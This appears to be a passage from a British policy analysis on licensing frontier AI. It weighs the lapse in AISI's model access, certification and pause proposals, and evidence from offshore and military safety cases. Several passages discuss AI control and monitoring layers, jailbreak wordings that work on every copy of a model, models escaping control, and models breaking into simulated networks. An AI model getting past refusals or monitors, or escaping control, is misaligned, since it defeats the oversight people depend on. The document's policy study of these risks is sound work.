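This is a good argument for caution. AISI has early access that no other government outside Washington has, and the companies that provide it are all foreign. Many in the debate go further and worry that a regulator would make developers less willing to talk to AISI. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected mandatory testing and warned that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it legislated alone. But Narayan's first fact is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it shows only that nobody has obtained early access by statute, not that a statute would drive developers away.

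Maynard also questioned how good the access was. He said AISI had been unable to verify how well the safeguards in the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked, and that its results for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were only interim, from a compressed testing period. Narayan disputed that AISI had been unable to evaluate the models, and offered to send the committee more detail. Narayan also called Britain's ability to get access "very tenuous", and events soon proved him right.

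On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only. AISI had not tested it. The *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to AISI, although it had given similar American organisations access. Kelly (2026) wrote in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described fears in Britain that only the US government would end up reviewing frontier models.

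The explanation emerged on 24 September, when *Politico* reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an American official who said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that AISI did not have access to Mythos 5.1. So the September reports were correct, with the qualification that Anthropic had announced the model's release only to a set of American organisations, not to the public.

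Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned 17 days after the *Politico* report. By then Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos 5.1 for almost six weeks. Narayan had reportedly lobbied Washington for the change. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that, when asked whether it would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

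Both sides can use this episode. It shows that cooperation can lapse with no British regulator to blame, so leaving the system alone does not guarantee access. But Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a rule against unapproved release in Britain would have had no release to block, and diplomacy restored access instead.

Ritchie's plan to keep the regulator separate from AISI is meant to address the worry about candour. He points out that financial regulation solved a similar problem decades ago, and that companies already trust AISI not to pass their secrets to the competition and communications regulators. Separation would help if a company feared that its disclosures would be used against it, but not if it were under instructions from the White House.

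Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should depend less on early access. It could build up Inspect, the open-source testing software that several other countries' institutes already use, and help set standards for private British testing firms, which the UK Accreditation Service could then certify. This would help if AISI lost early access, although a certified firm would also need access to a model to test it.

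In August, Narayan told Reuters that Britain would consider regulation if voluntary testing was no longer enough to protect the public. The events of September were a fair test of that condition, and the government responded by negotiating.

### Regulating companies and preparing for harm

Ball objects to using the model as the unit of regulation. A law that covers every model above a fixed threshold will apply only to the leading companies at first, but the frontier moves so fast that the law will soon cover smaller firms that may not be able to comply. Developers also keep changing models after release, updating their weights almost every week. Thresholds can also fail when training methods change. Some missed models that were plainly at the frontier once developers began to get large gains from training models to reason after the main training run. If developers learn to build models that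 keep learning in use, it may become hard to say where one model ends and the next begins.

Ball would regulate the company, including every model it builds for internal or public use, its research practices and its approach to security. He thinks a central government regulator would adapt too slowly, so he would have private bodies certify developers. The government would authorise and oversee these bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. Developers could choose whether to join. Those that did would have to meet a heightened standard of care, and in return the law would protect them from tort claims (civil suits for damages) over their customers' misuse of their models.

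The criticism of model licensing is a good one against a simple licence for each model, but it applies less to British major-hazard law. Nuclear licences and offshore safety cases cover how the company manages its work, and the rules on material change cover later alterations. A British-style regime for AI could therefore make the company the dutyholder and still require permission for particular steps, such as the first internal use of a much more capable model.

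The weaker part of the proposal is the incentive to join, which depends on how much the developer fears being sued. Suppose that certification costs £3 million and a developer faces a 1 per cent chance each year of losing a £500 million case over a customer's misuse. The protection is worth about £5 million a year, so the developer should join. If courts seldom blame developers for what customers do, and the chance is only 0.1 per cent, the protection is worth £500,000 and the developer should stay out. The scheme is therefore weakest where victims already find it hardest to sue, and the Commons committee thinks that Britain's arrangements for redress are inadequate. When developers do join, some victims lose their claims against them.

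Competition between certifiers is also a risk, because a developer may prefer the most lenient one. Ball recognises this and includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. Offshore operators also choose their own verifiers, but HSE still has to accept the safety case. Under Ball's proposal, no regulator would make the final decision on each case.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan reject both the status quo and the idea that superintelligence is about to remake society. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they think AI's effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results someone can check and on open-ended ones. They therefore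 want institutional reform, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

Resilience means making it harder for an attack or accident to do damage, and easier to recover from one. Its main advantage is that it works whoever built the model. A hospital that has fixed its software is safer from attacks that use Chinese or American models, and from ordinary criminals. Narayan told MPs in July that Britain could not stop capable models, many of them with open weights, from coming out of China, and so had to prepare for the risks instead of trying to contain them.

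Resilience works less well against some dangers than others. Ritchie distinguishes risks where defence is easier than attack from those where attack is easier. Making a lethal virus is much easier than stopping one, because an attacker who fails can try again, while people die if a vaccine comes late. In those cases, keeping dangerous abilities out of attackers' hands matters more than strengthening everyone's defences. Even in cyber security, where defenders can benefit from AI, finding a weakness protects a service only if someone can identify the affected systems and deploy a fix, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out.

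The two approaches are compatible, and COMAH already combines them by requiring both a safety report and emergency plans at the largest chemical sites. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan give a strong reason not to rely on permission alone, but little reason to do without it.

### Pauses and fixed limits on capability

Some critics object that a permission regime considers one model at a time. Suppose a regulator accepts any model whose chance of causing a catastrophe is below one in 10,000 a year, and ten developers each keep three accepted models in service. If the risks are independent and every model is at the limit, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 0.3 per cent in any year and about 3 per cent over ten years. The combined risk could reach this level even if the regulator applied its rule correctly every time. Offshore engineers add up the ways one platform's refuge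 could fail, but HSE does not set a limit on the combined risk of every platform in the North Sea.

Case-by-case approval may also make it hard to refuse the next model. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, the developer can cite the previous approval as a precedent. Critics who think a sufficiently capable model could escape control altogether want development to stop before that point, even if the developer's safety documents are good.

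Calls for a slowdown grew louder in 2026, though many did not ask for a general pause. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over what he saw as the companies' failure to "act responsibly", and said that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to Breese. In September, Amodei called for developers to slow down, a much milder measure than the bans ControlAI proposes.

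On 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made the most specific proposal. They suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Their proposal resembles a series of hold points, except that a nuclear operator needs a regulator's consent to pass one. If the developers ran the scheme themselves, each would rely on its competitors to admit that they were not ready.

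Any such limit needs a measure of ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A tester gives the model a passage one word at a time and records the probability that the model had assigned to each word that actually came next. For a passage of n words the perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/8 to the four words of a passage. The product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average the model was as unsure as someone choosing between four equally likely words. A better model scores lower, and a perfect one would score 1. Measuring perplexity requires no exam questions, and people can attempt the same guessing task, so a regulator could in principle limit how far ahead of them a model may get.

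Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for completing tasks, such as fixing a program or finding a security flaw. This can make the model far more useful and more dangerous without improving its next-word predictions. A developer close to the limit would therefore have a reason to stop improving those predictions and spend the money on reinforcement learning instead. The thresholds that missed the reasoning models failed in much the same way.

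Kaplan's objections are to the measure, and a better one might meet them. But any single number will give developers an incentive to improve whatever it leaves out. That is a reason to prefer a safety case, where a regulator can ask about anything relevant. Supporters of a cap could answer that a number is much harder to dispute than a long document. COMAH uses both, since a fixed tonnage determines who must write a report and inspectors then judge the report.

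A permission regime can also become an undeclared pause. If developers have to show that a model is safe, and nobody can show this for models above some level of capability, the regulator will refuse all such models until the science improves. HSE treats some risks as intolerable however much the operator would save by running them. A regulator might not be as firm with an industry of this size, so campaigners for a fixed limit have reason to want Parliament to set it in advance.

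The main objection to a pause is that Britain could not bring one about. It has none of the leading developers, and stopping work at a few American companies would leave Chinese ones free to continue. Companies that agreed a pause among themselves might also breach competition law. Ball notes that antitrust law makes it risky for developers even to share safety information directly, and that a government or private body would have to act as a go-between.

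### The government's position

The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) lists the measures that the government announced on 12 October 2026, which mostly deal with resilience. The government will extend a programme in which two pilots used frontier AI to find and fix more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in its systems. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre are working out how to respond to a serious incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies that governments usually plan for. Ministers will also consider rules on reporting AI incidents and near misses, partly through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. They have promised to support research into AI verification, meaning ways to check developers' claims about how they built and tested their systems.

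On 30 November Burnham set out four principles before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees. Byrne published the transcript.

- Humans must keep control at every level, which includes being able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and to intervene.
- Developers must be transparent about the risks they know of, and report incidents rapidly.
- Independent experts must be able to check whether developers are managing the risks.
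- AI must be a force for good, and developers should concentrate powerful models in the hands of good actors and keep them from bad ones.

Burnham said that the principles had come partly from conversations with the leading developers, including Anthropic, some of whom were worried about the lack of guardrails. He said the matter was urgent because the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He offered the principles as the start of an international conversation that Britain will lead when it takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) likewise describes the statement as a call for nations to act together. According to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026), the government wants to turn the principles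 into an agreement called the Manchester Compact.

The first three principles correspond to the means to shut down, the duty to report and the independent verifier that an offshore operator must already have. None of them would make a developer wait for permission. In his speech on 12 October, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", and then asked the companies to make the decision that a regulator makes under a permission regime: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

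## Whether permission regimes prevent major accidents

Supporters of a permission tier for AI assume that permission regimes have made older industries safer, and few of their critics dispute this. Britain has had no offshore disaster like Piper Alpha since it began requiring operators to have accepted safety cases, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because disasters are rare and much else changed offshore at the same time.

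### Deaths and leaks offshore

A written answer in Hansard (1999) gives deaths in the British oil and gas extraction industry, on land and at sea. Excluding Piper Alpha, 45 people died in the six years to 1991–92 and 17 in the next six. Eleven of the 45 died in one helicopter crash near the Cormorant Alpha platform, but deaths halved even without that crash. Major injuries fell from 88 in 1991–92 to 42 in 1994–95. New reporting rules make later years hard to compare.

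The timing makes it harder to credit the permission regime with the improvement. The safety case regulations took effect in May 1993, but HSE had accepted only 89 cases by the end of March 1995, so much of the improvement came while operators were still writing their safety cases or waiting for HSE to assess them. Writing the cases may have helped, since companies had to look for hazards in their own operations, but the ban on operating without an accepted case did not apply to existing installations until the end of November 1995.

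Offshore deaths have stayed low since. HSE's *Offshore Statistics & Regulatory Activity Report 2021* (2022) records four in the ten years from 2012. Moore's *Nearly One-Third of Offshore Safety Checks Fail to Meet Standards* (2025) summarises HSE's report for 2024, which recorded no deaths that year and two in the past decade, in a workforce of about 23,000. HSE excludes flights to and from the platforms because the aviation regulator oversees them, so its figures omit the four people killed in a helicopter crash off Shetland in August 2013.

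The four deaths on HSE's list happened one or two a year, in accidents such as a fall from height. Safety cases deal mainly with events that could kill many people at once, so a better measure is the number of hydrocarbon releases (unintended escapes of oil, gas or fuel). HSE classes each as major, significant or minor. According to HSE's *Offshore Hydrocarbon Releases Down in 2001/2*, its records begin in October 1992, so they can't be compared with the years before safety cases. The 2025 figures in this table are provisional and come from the *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2026* (2026), hosted by the industry body Offshore Energies UK (OEUK).

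| Year | Major | Significant | Minor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–98 | 13 | 139 | 66 | 218 |
| 2001–02 | 4 | 109 | 128 | 241 |
| 2012 | 8 | 39 | 58 | 105 |
| 2021 | 1 | 15 | 53 | 91, including 22 spills of diesel, helicopter fuel and the like |
| 2025 | 0 | 19 | 48 | 67 |

Major and significant releases together fell from 152 in 1997–98 to 16 in 2021, but not steadily. Mondaq's *HSE warns oil and gas industry to improve offshore safety* reports that they rose from 61 to 85 between 2008–09 and 2009–10. Chris Flint, then HSE's director of energy, later said that several releases had come "perilously close to disaster", according to SPE, the petroleum engineers' society. Total releases rose to 92 in 2024 before falling again. In February 2026 half a tonne of hydraulic oil escaped on Piper B, the platform that replaced Piper Alpha, in the first major release since 2021.

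### What else changed

North Sea output peaked at 4.5 million barrels of oil equivalent a day in 1999, and HSE's figures imply that it had fallen to about 1.4 million by 2021. HSE reports 67 releases for each million barrels a day of output in both 2012 and 2021. This comparison is a little unfair to the industry, because the 2021 figure includes 28 releases that operators reported only under European rules that did not yet apply in 2012. Excluding them leaves 63 of the 91 releases in 2021 and lowers that year's rate to about 46, nearly a third below the 2012 rate. Output is also an imperfect basis for comparison, because an old platform producing very little can have as many joints and valves that might leak as it did at peak production.

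Operators also spent heavily on safety for reasons other than safety cases. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) puts the industry's spending in response to Piper Alpha and the Cullen report at £2.3 billion to £2.6 billion by the end of 1995, and attributes about half of it to the safety case regulations. The rest included emergency shutdown valves on pipelines, which separate regulations had required since 1989. Burst gas pipelines fed the fire that destroyed Piper Alpha, and these valves are designed to shut off that gas. Researchers from Aberdeen University surveyed 21 companies for HSE, and nine said the safety case regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Ten of the other 12 said the main influence was Cullen's report.

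HSE also compared the risk estimates in 13 safety cases before and after the improvements operators had planned. Expected deaths on these installations fell 70 per cent, from four a year to 1.19. Three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of the reduction. The operators' own staff and contractors made the estimates, and HSE warned that other influences had probably contributed to the fall.

The starting figure also looks high. The 13 installations had about 8 per cent of the offshore workforce, so if everyone had faced the same risk, the industry would have lost 4 ÷ 0.08, or 50 people a year. Woolfson, in *Safety on North Sea oil platforms is being hampered*, counts 400 deaths in 25 years, or 16 a year, including those on Piper Alpha. Either these installations were unusually dangerous or the estimates were too high, in which case the calculation overstates the number of lives the improvements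 would save.

The most careful statistical study is *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, by the Aberdeen economists Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp. It estimates how the number of releases changed from 1995 to 2011, controlling for installations' type, age, location and water depth. Releases fell by 3.2 per cent a year, or about 40 per cent over the period. The economists attribute the decline to the commitment of both operators and the regulator.

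Their results give the regulations weaker support than that. When they add the price of oil to the model, the downward trend is no longer statistically significant. When they estimate each year separately, releases stay close to the 1995 level until 2004 and then drop, reaching 42 per cent below it in 2008. A regime fully in force by the end of 1995 should probably have shown results sooner. Their estimate for 2011 is nearly five times the 1995 level, which is hard to believe, so the single-year estimates should be treated with caution. The study also has no comparison group, because every installation was under the same regime.

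Counting disasters cannot settle whether safety cases prevent them. The North Sea had one disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha in the 25 years between the first gas production in 1967 and the first safety case regulations in 1992. If safety cases made no difference and such disasters continued at an average of one every 25 years, the chance of having none in the 34 years since would be e^(−34/25), or about 26 per cent. The chance would be higher in practice, because the industry has shrunk. The absence of a second Piper Alpha is therefore only weak evidence that safety cases work.

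### The Gulf of Mexico

The nearest thing to a comparison group is the Gulf of Mexico, where the United States kept a system of detailed rules and inspections. A blowout there on 20 April 2010 destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed 11 people. The presidential commission on the disaster compared American and European death rates per hour worked, and Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report—2* sets out the results. The American rate was five times the European rate in drilling contractors' figures for 2004 to 2009, nearly four times in oil producers' figures for the same years, and eight times in the regulators' own figures for 2007 to 2009.

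The size of the gap depends partly on the quality of the American data. The National Academies found that American companies' reporting of hours worked before 2010 was apparently inconsistent or incomplete, and missing hours make a death rate look higher than it was. The gap also depends on whether transport deaths are counted. CDC, the American public health agency, counted 128 deaths in offshore oil and gas work from 2003 to 2010, 65 of them in transport, mostly by air. HSE's figures exclude such flights, so a comparison that included them only for the United States could roughly double the apparent gap. Even if halved, the smallest of the commission's three ratios would still favour Europe by about two to one.

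It is harder to say which feature of European law is responsible. Norway, which has a large share of the European industry, also sets goals and leaves the method to companies, but it does not require a British-style safety case that the regulator must accept. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for goal-setting with a competent regulator than for requiring the regulator to accept a safety case. Death rates also mostly reflect everyday accidents, and a company that is good at preventing falls can still be poor at preventing explosions.

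### Buncefield

In the early hours of 11 December 2005, a tank at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire overflowed while a pipeline was filling it with petrol. The vapour exploded at about six o'clock and started a fire that burned for days. Forty-three people were hurt, but nobody died, largely because it was a Sunday and the nearby offices were almost empty.

Buncefield was an upper-tier COMAH site, with the heaviest duties under that regime. The tank's gauge had stuck, as it had 14 times since the end of August. A separate switch should have cut off the flow when the tank was full, but it needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the right position, and nobody had fitted one. A safety report can describe such a switch correctly and still not prevent an accident if the people who install and test the switch do not know how it works.

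The explosion was also far stronger than experts had expected. HSE's advice on building near fuel depots had assumed that the worst accident would be a burning pool of fuel, and the designers of Piper Alpha had made a similar assumption about fire. If the regulator and the operator overlook the same kind of accident, the regulator may find nothing wrong with a report that omits it. After the explosion, regulators and the industry agreed detailed standards for preventing overfilling, including automatic shut-off systems independent of the gauges. Detailed rules suit overfilling, as they suited the power-press accidents of the 1960s.

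### Poor maintenance on accepted platforms

In Key Programme 3, which ran from 2004 to 2007, HSE inspectors checked how operators maintained safety-critical equipment on nearly 100 offshore installations, all of which needed accepted safety cases. The Lloyd's List article *HSE sounds alarm over UK offshore rig safety standards* reported that HSE had condemned North Sea operators' standards. HSE also concluded that many senior managers did not properly understand how poor maintenance weakened their defences against a major accident.

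Offshore Technology quotes concern about "the variance not only between, but within, companies". A company could maintain one platform well and neglect another, even though the same managers were responsible for both and the same regulator had accepted both safety cases. Acceptance evidently did not guarantee a common minimum standard.

Inspectors still find a lot wrong. They rated 26 per cent of the topics they inspected as poor or worse in 2021, and 30 per cent in 2024. According to Moore, they found 616 breaches in 2024, issued 23 enforcement notices and prosecuted nobody. HSE warns in *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025) that isolation failures are still one of the main causes of releases. Isolation means sealing off equipment before people work on it, and a failure to do this properly started the Piper Alpha fire. At a May 2025 meeting between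 the regulator, industry and unions, the RMT union reported maintenance backlogs and workers "more worried about jobs than safety", according to the minutes (HSE, 2025).

Given these findings, critics of the regime can rightly say that 30 years of safety cases have not fixed the basic problem. Defenders are also right that HSE knows about the poor maintenance because the regime pays inspectors to look for it, and that major releases have still become very rare. But their point is more about inspection than about safety cases.

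### The Nimrod safety case

The clearest failure of a safety case was in the Royal Air Force. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire shortly after refuelling in the air over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked into a compartment and touched a very hot air pipe. The danger came from the aircraft's design and later modifications, including the refuelling equipment that the air force added during the Falklands War in 1982. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, reviewed the loss for the government and reported in October 2009.

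BAE Systems, the company responsible for the Nimrod's design, drew up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005 with the Ministry of Defence team that managed it. Staff surveyed the aircraft for hazards, which engineers then assessed largely at their desks. The work became rushed towards the end. When BAE handed over its work in 2004, it had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and about 30 per cent unclassified, and Haddon-Cave found that it had not made this clear to the ministry. QinetiQ, the defence research company acting as independent adviser, did not ask hard questions, and the ministry's team dealt with the remaining hazards without proper analysis.

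Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He thought it had been the best chance to find the design flaws before they killed anyone. People on all sides had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that. He also criticised safety cases in general for being too long, relying on outside consultants and leaving out the people who operate the equipment.

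He recommended keeping them but renaming them "risk cases", to make their authors think about what could go wrong. He wanted them to be short, easy to understand, proportionate to the risk and mostly written in-house. He also recommended an independent regulator for military airworthiness, and the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010. The ministry did not keep the new name. It reviewed and rejected risk cases (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*).

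Unlike an offshore installation, the Nimrod did not need permission from an outside regulator to operate. The aircraft was already in service, and the Ministry of Defence owned it, paid for the safety case and judged whether it was good enough. The case is therefore strong evidence against relying on a written safety case, but weaker evidence against requiring permission from an independent regulator.

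### Confirmation bias and the defenders' reply

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, thinks the fault is in the safety case method. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and discount evidence that it is not, which psychologists call confirmation bias. For example, an engineer who has to argue that fuel will not reach a hot pipe might cite 30 years without a fire. Leveson wants safety engineers to look instead for every way that fuel could reach the pipe, which would lead them to check for worn seals and ask where the drips go.

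A sceptical independent reviewer helps only partly, because the reviewer starts from a document whose writers chose the evidence and may not know what they left out. Buhl and colleagues report the wider criticism, from Leveson and others, that safety cases can give false assurance because they are so hard to write and review well.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at York, answer that critics are describing safety cases done badly. They call the result "paper safety", a document that merely confirms what its writers already believed. They say a proper safety case starts with the first design decisions and continues until the system is retired, and its writers collect evidence about risk throughout. They point out that engineers consider an aircraft safe because it was designed carefully, not just because it didn't crash in tests.

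This is a fair description of good practice, and Haddon-Cave would have agreed with much of it. Its weakness as a defence of the method is that if every failure shows only that somebody did the safety case badly, no accident could ever count as evidence against safety cases. A legislator has to judge safety cases as companies write them, under deadlines and with money at stake. The Nimrod team had good engineers and years to do the work, and still produced a poor one.

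There is very little direct evidence to settle the argument. Buhl and colleagues cite one review that found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and another that explains why the rarity of major accidents makes such evidence hard to get. They also cite a survey in which most practitioners considered safety cases effective. In HSE's surveys in the 1990s, 72 per cent of offshore workers were more confident that operators were managing risks because every installation would need an accepted safety case. However, more than one in five of those surveyed thought that HSE wrote the safety cases.

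### Why the railways gave them up

When the government broke up British Rail, it required train companies to have safety cases from 1994. At first Railtrack, the private company that owned the track, accepted the train companies' cases, and HSE accepted Railtrack's, so a commercial company was judging the safety of its own customers. After a collision at Ladbroke Grove in west London killed 31 people in October 1999, the government changed the rules so that HSE accepted all the safety cases directly.

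In 2006 new regulations replaced railway safety cases with safety certificates for train companies and safety authorisations for the companies that run the track. The main reason was a 2004 European directive that set up a common system to make it easier for train companies to work across borders. The change also reduced paperwork, because a company now has to show the regulator that it has a sound safety management system rather than submit a full argument covering all its risks. It must still assess those risks, and it still needs a certificate to run trains.

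No passenger died in a train accident on the main line between the derailments at Grayrigg in Cumbria in February 2007 and near Stonehaven in Scotland in August 2020. Little of this can be credited to the certificates that replaced safety cases, because by the end of 2003 the railways had fitted equipment that automatically brakes many trains that pass a red signal. But there is no sign in the record that safety got worse after the change.

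### The parts of the regime with evidence behind them

The best evidence for making operators wait for permission comes from HSE's review of the first safety cases. By the end of March 1995 it had raised 13 issues that operators had to resolve before it would accept their cases, and 575 more that might have prevented acceptance. About 45 per cent of the issues concerned engineering, 40 per cent concerned the analysis of hazards and the rest concerned management. One operator agreed to add heat protection to the routes to the lifeboats, and another replaced six mooring lines. The owner of one drilling rig could not show that the risks to its crew were tolerable, withdrew the safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain. These changes made particular installations safer, whatever happened to the overall statistics. Operators would have had less reason to agree to them if they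 could have started work anyway.

There is also some evidence that inspection helps. In the Aberdeen study, releases began to fall clearly only after 2004, when HSE started its three-year inspection programme, and not when safety cases were introduced. HSE had also set targets for cutting the most serious releases from 113 in 2001–02 to 60 by 2007–08, according to its *Offshore hydrocarbon releases 2001-2008*. They were down to 61 the year after that deadline, but then jumped to 85. The industry responded with its own target of halving reportable releases in three years, and had cut them by 49 per cent by March 2013, according to Offshore Energy's *O&G UK reports decrease in reportable hydrocarbon releases*. This suggests that releases fall when somebody counts them and presses operators to act, and can rise again when attention moves elsewhere. However, there are only a few data points,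 and rising oil prices or new equipment could explain part of the pattern.

Britain has no good figures on whether independent verification offshore prevents accidents. Wilson (2025) records that 60 to 65 per cent of releases come from problems with the integrity of equipment, which verifiers are supposed to catch. The strongest evidence comes from the American navy. It lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, when the *Thresher* sank with 129 people on board. It then created SUBSAFE, a programme that certifies a submarine only if test records and other hard evidence exist for each part that keeps water out or brings the boat back to the surface. It has not lost a certified submarine since. The navy had been losing one submarine every three years on average, so luck cannot explain more than 60 years without a loss, although submarines have improved in other ways.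 Leveson regards SUBSAFE as a model. The programme requires permission and independent checks, but no written argument that the submarine is safe.

The evidence for an independent regulator comes mostly from places that lacked one. Nobody outside the Ministry of Defence blocked the Nimrod safety case, and until 2010 one American agency both collected oil revenue and regulated offshore safety. The government then split that agency up, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2016), which investigates industrial accidents, warned that "a culture of minimal regulatory compliance" continued in the Gulf of Mexico and that the regulator still lacked the power to oversee companies' efforts actively. Separating the regulator from the industry's promoters had not given it the authority to demand more than the rules required.

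## Whether a sound safety case can be written for a frontier model

When HSE assessed the first offshore safety cases, inspectors and operators knew roughly what a good one should contain, because they had years of records on leaks, fires and failed valves. Frontier AI has no comparable records, and developers have only recently begun to write anything like a safety case. Outside experts have now reviewed several of these documents in detail, and their reviews are better evidence than arguments about whether the method could work in principle.

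### The four parts of an AI safety case

Buhl and colleagues illustrate the scope, objectives, arguments and evidence of a safety case with a sketch for an imaginary general-purpose model.

The scope describes the system and the conditions under which the case holds. The model in the sketch has a trillion parameters and took 10²⁶ operations to train. Anyone with a free account can use it through the developer's servers, while an AI assistant monitors for misuse and alerts staff. Scope is a particular problem for general-purpose models because nobody can examine every way people might use them. Buhl and colleagues therefore think some future cases may have to cover particular applications instead of general release.

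The objectives define what counts as safe enough, which in the sketch is a yearly chance of no more than one in ten million of an event that kills 1,000 people. A developer could also use a comparison, as makers of self-driving cars do when they promise that their cars will be at least as safe as a human driver, or a substitute measure, such as a limit on dangerous abilities. Under regulation, the regulator would usually set the objectives.

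The arguments connect the objectives to the evidence. The sketch's inability argument is that the model could not do serious harm because it stays below a "red line" for each dangerous ability. A reviewer has to check both that the red lines are in the right places and that the model is below them. For example, strong evidence that a model cannot help to make a virus does not show that it cannot help with hacking, so a case that omitted hacking would fail however good its tests were.

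The evidence in the sketch includes test results, reports from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave, expert advice on the red lines and a forecast of how much the model might improve after release. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that such a case would be good enough, even for near-future models.

### Why nobody can show one in ten million

If an accident has a chance p of happening each year, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 0.05 after about 3/p years, so a developer needs that many years without an accident to be 95 per cent confident that the true annual chance is below p. For a chance of one in ten million, that means running the model for 30 million years without an accident. Thirty similar models that each ran for a year without a catastrophe would show only that the annual chance was probably below one in ten.

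Testing individual requests does not solve the problem. Suppose a model answers a billion requests a day, or about 3.7 × 10¹¹ a year. To meet the objective, the average chance that a request leads to a catastrophe must be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹. A million test requests without a failure would show only that the chance was probably below 3 × 10⁻⁶, which is about ten trillion times the required limit.

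Nobody can watch a chemical plant for 30 million years either, so engineers reach such low figures by multiplying rates they have measured, as they do for a platform's refuge. Suppose that a pressure surge happens once in ten years. Technicians test 10,000 relief valves and find 100 stuck, so a valve fails one time in 100. Similar tests show that the shutdown system fails one time in 1,000, and past leaks show that one in ten ignites. The chance of a fire is then 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 × 1/10, or one in ten million a year. This holds only if the failures are independent, and one careless maintenance team could disable both the valve and the shutdown system, but engineers can look for such links.

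A frontier model has no parts with known failure rates. Its developer can add layers of protection, such as a filter on requests and a system that monitors accounts, and can measure how often each layer stops the attacks that testers have thought of, but not how often it would stop attacks that nobody has thought of yet. The layers may also share weaknesses, particularly if the filter is an AI model with similar training. Because every copy of a model is the same, a wording that gets past one copy's refusals will probably work on all of them. The figure in the sketch is a reasonable statement of what society might want, but for these reasons no present method could show that a model meets it.

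### The declining value of inability arguments

Buhl and colleagues describe several alternatives to an inability argument. A control argument is that safeguards would stop the model from causing serious harm, and a trustworthiness argument is that the model would reliably not cause such harm. Deference, the least developed type, relies on other AI systems' assessments that the model is safe.

Inability arguments are the simplest because a developer need not know a model's goals, or whether its safeguards work, if the model cannot cause the harm. In 2024 AISI thought they were enough for the models of the time, which lacked the abilities needed for the most severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control. It also said that nobody could yet write a full safety case for much more advanced models. Buhl and colleagues expected inability arguments to weaken as models improved.

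The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitated a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes the results on the hardest, Zero Energy. Unlike the earlier range, it has strong security controls and no deliberate weaknesses. Both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

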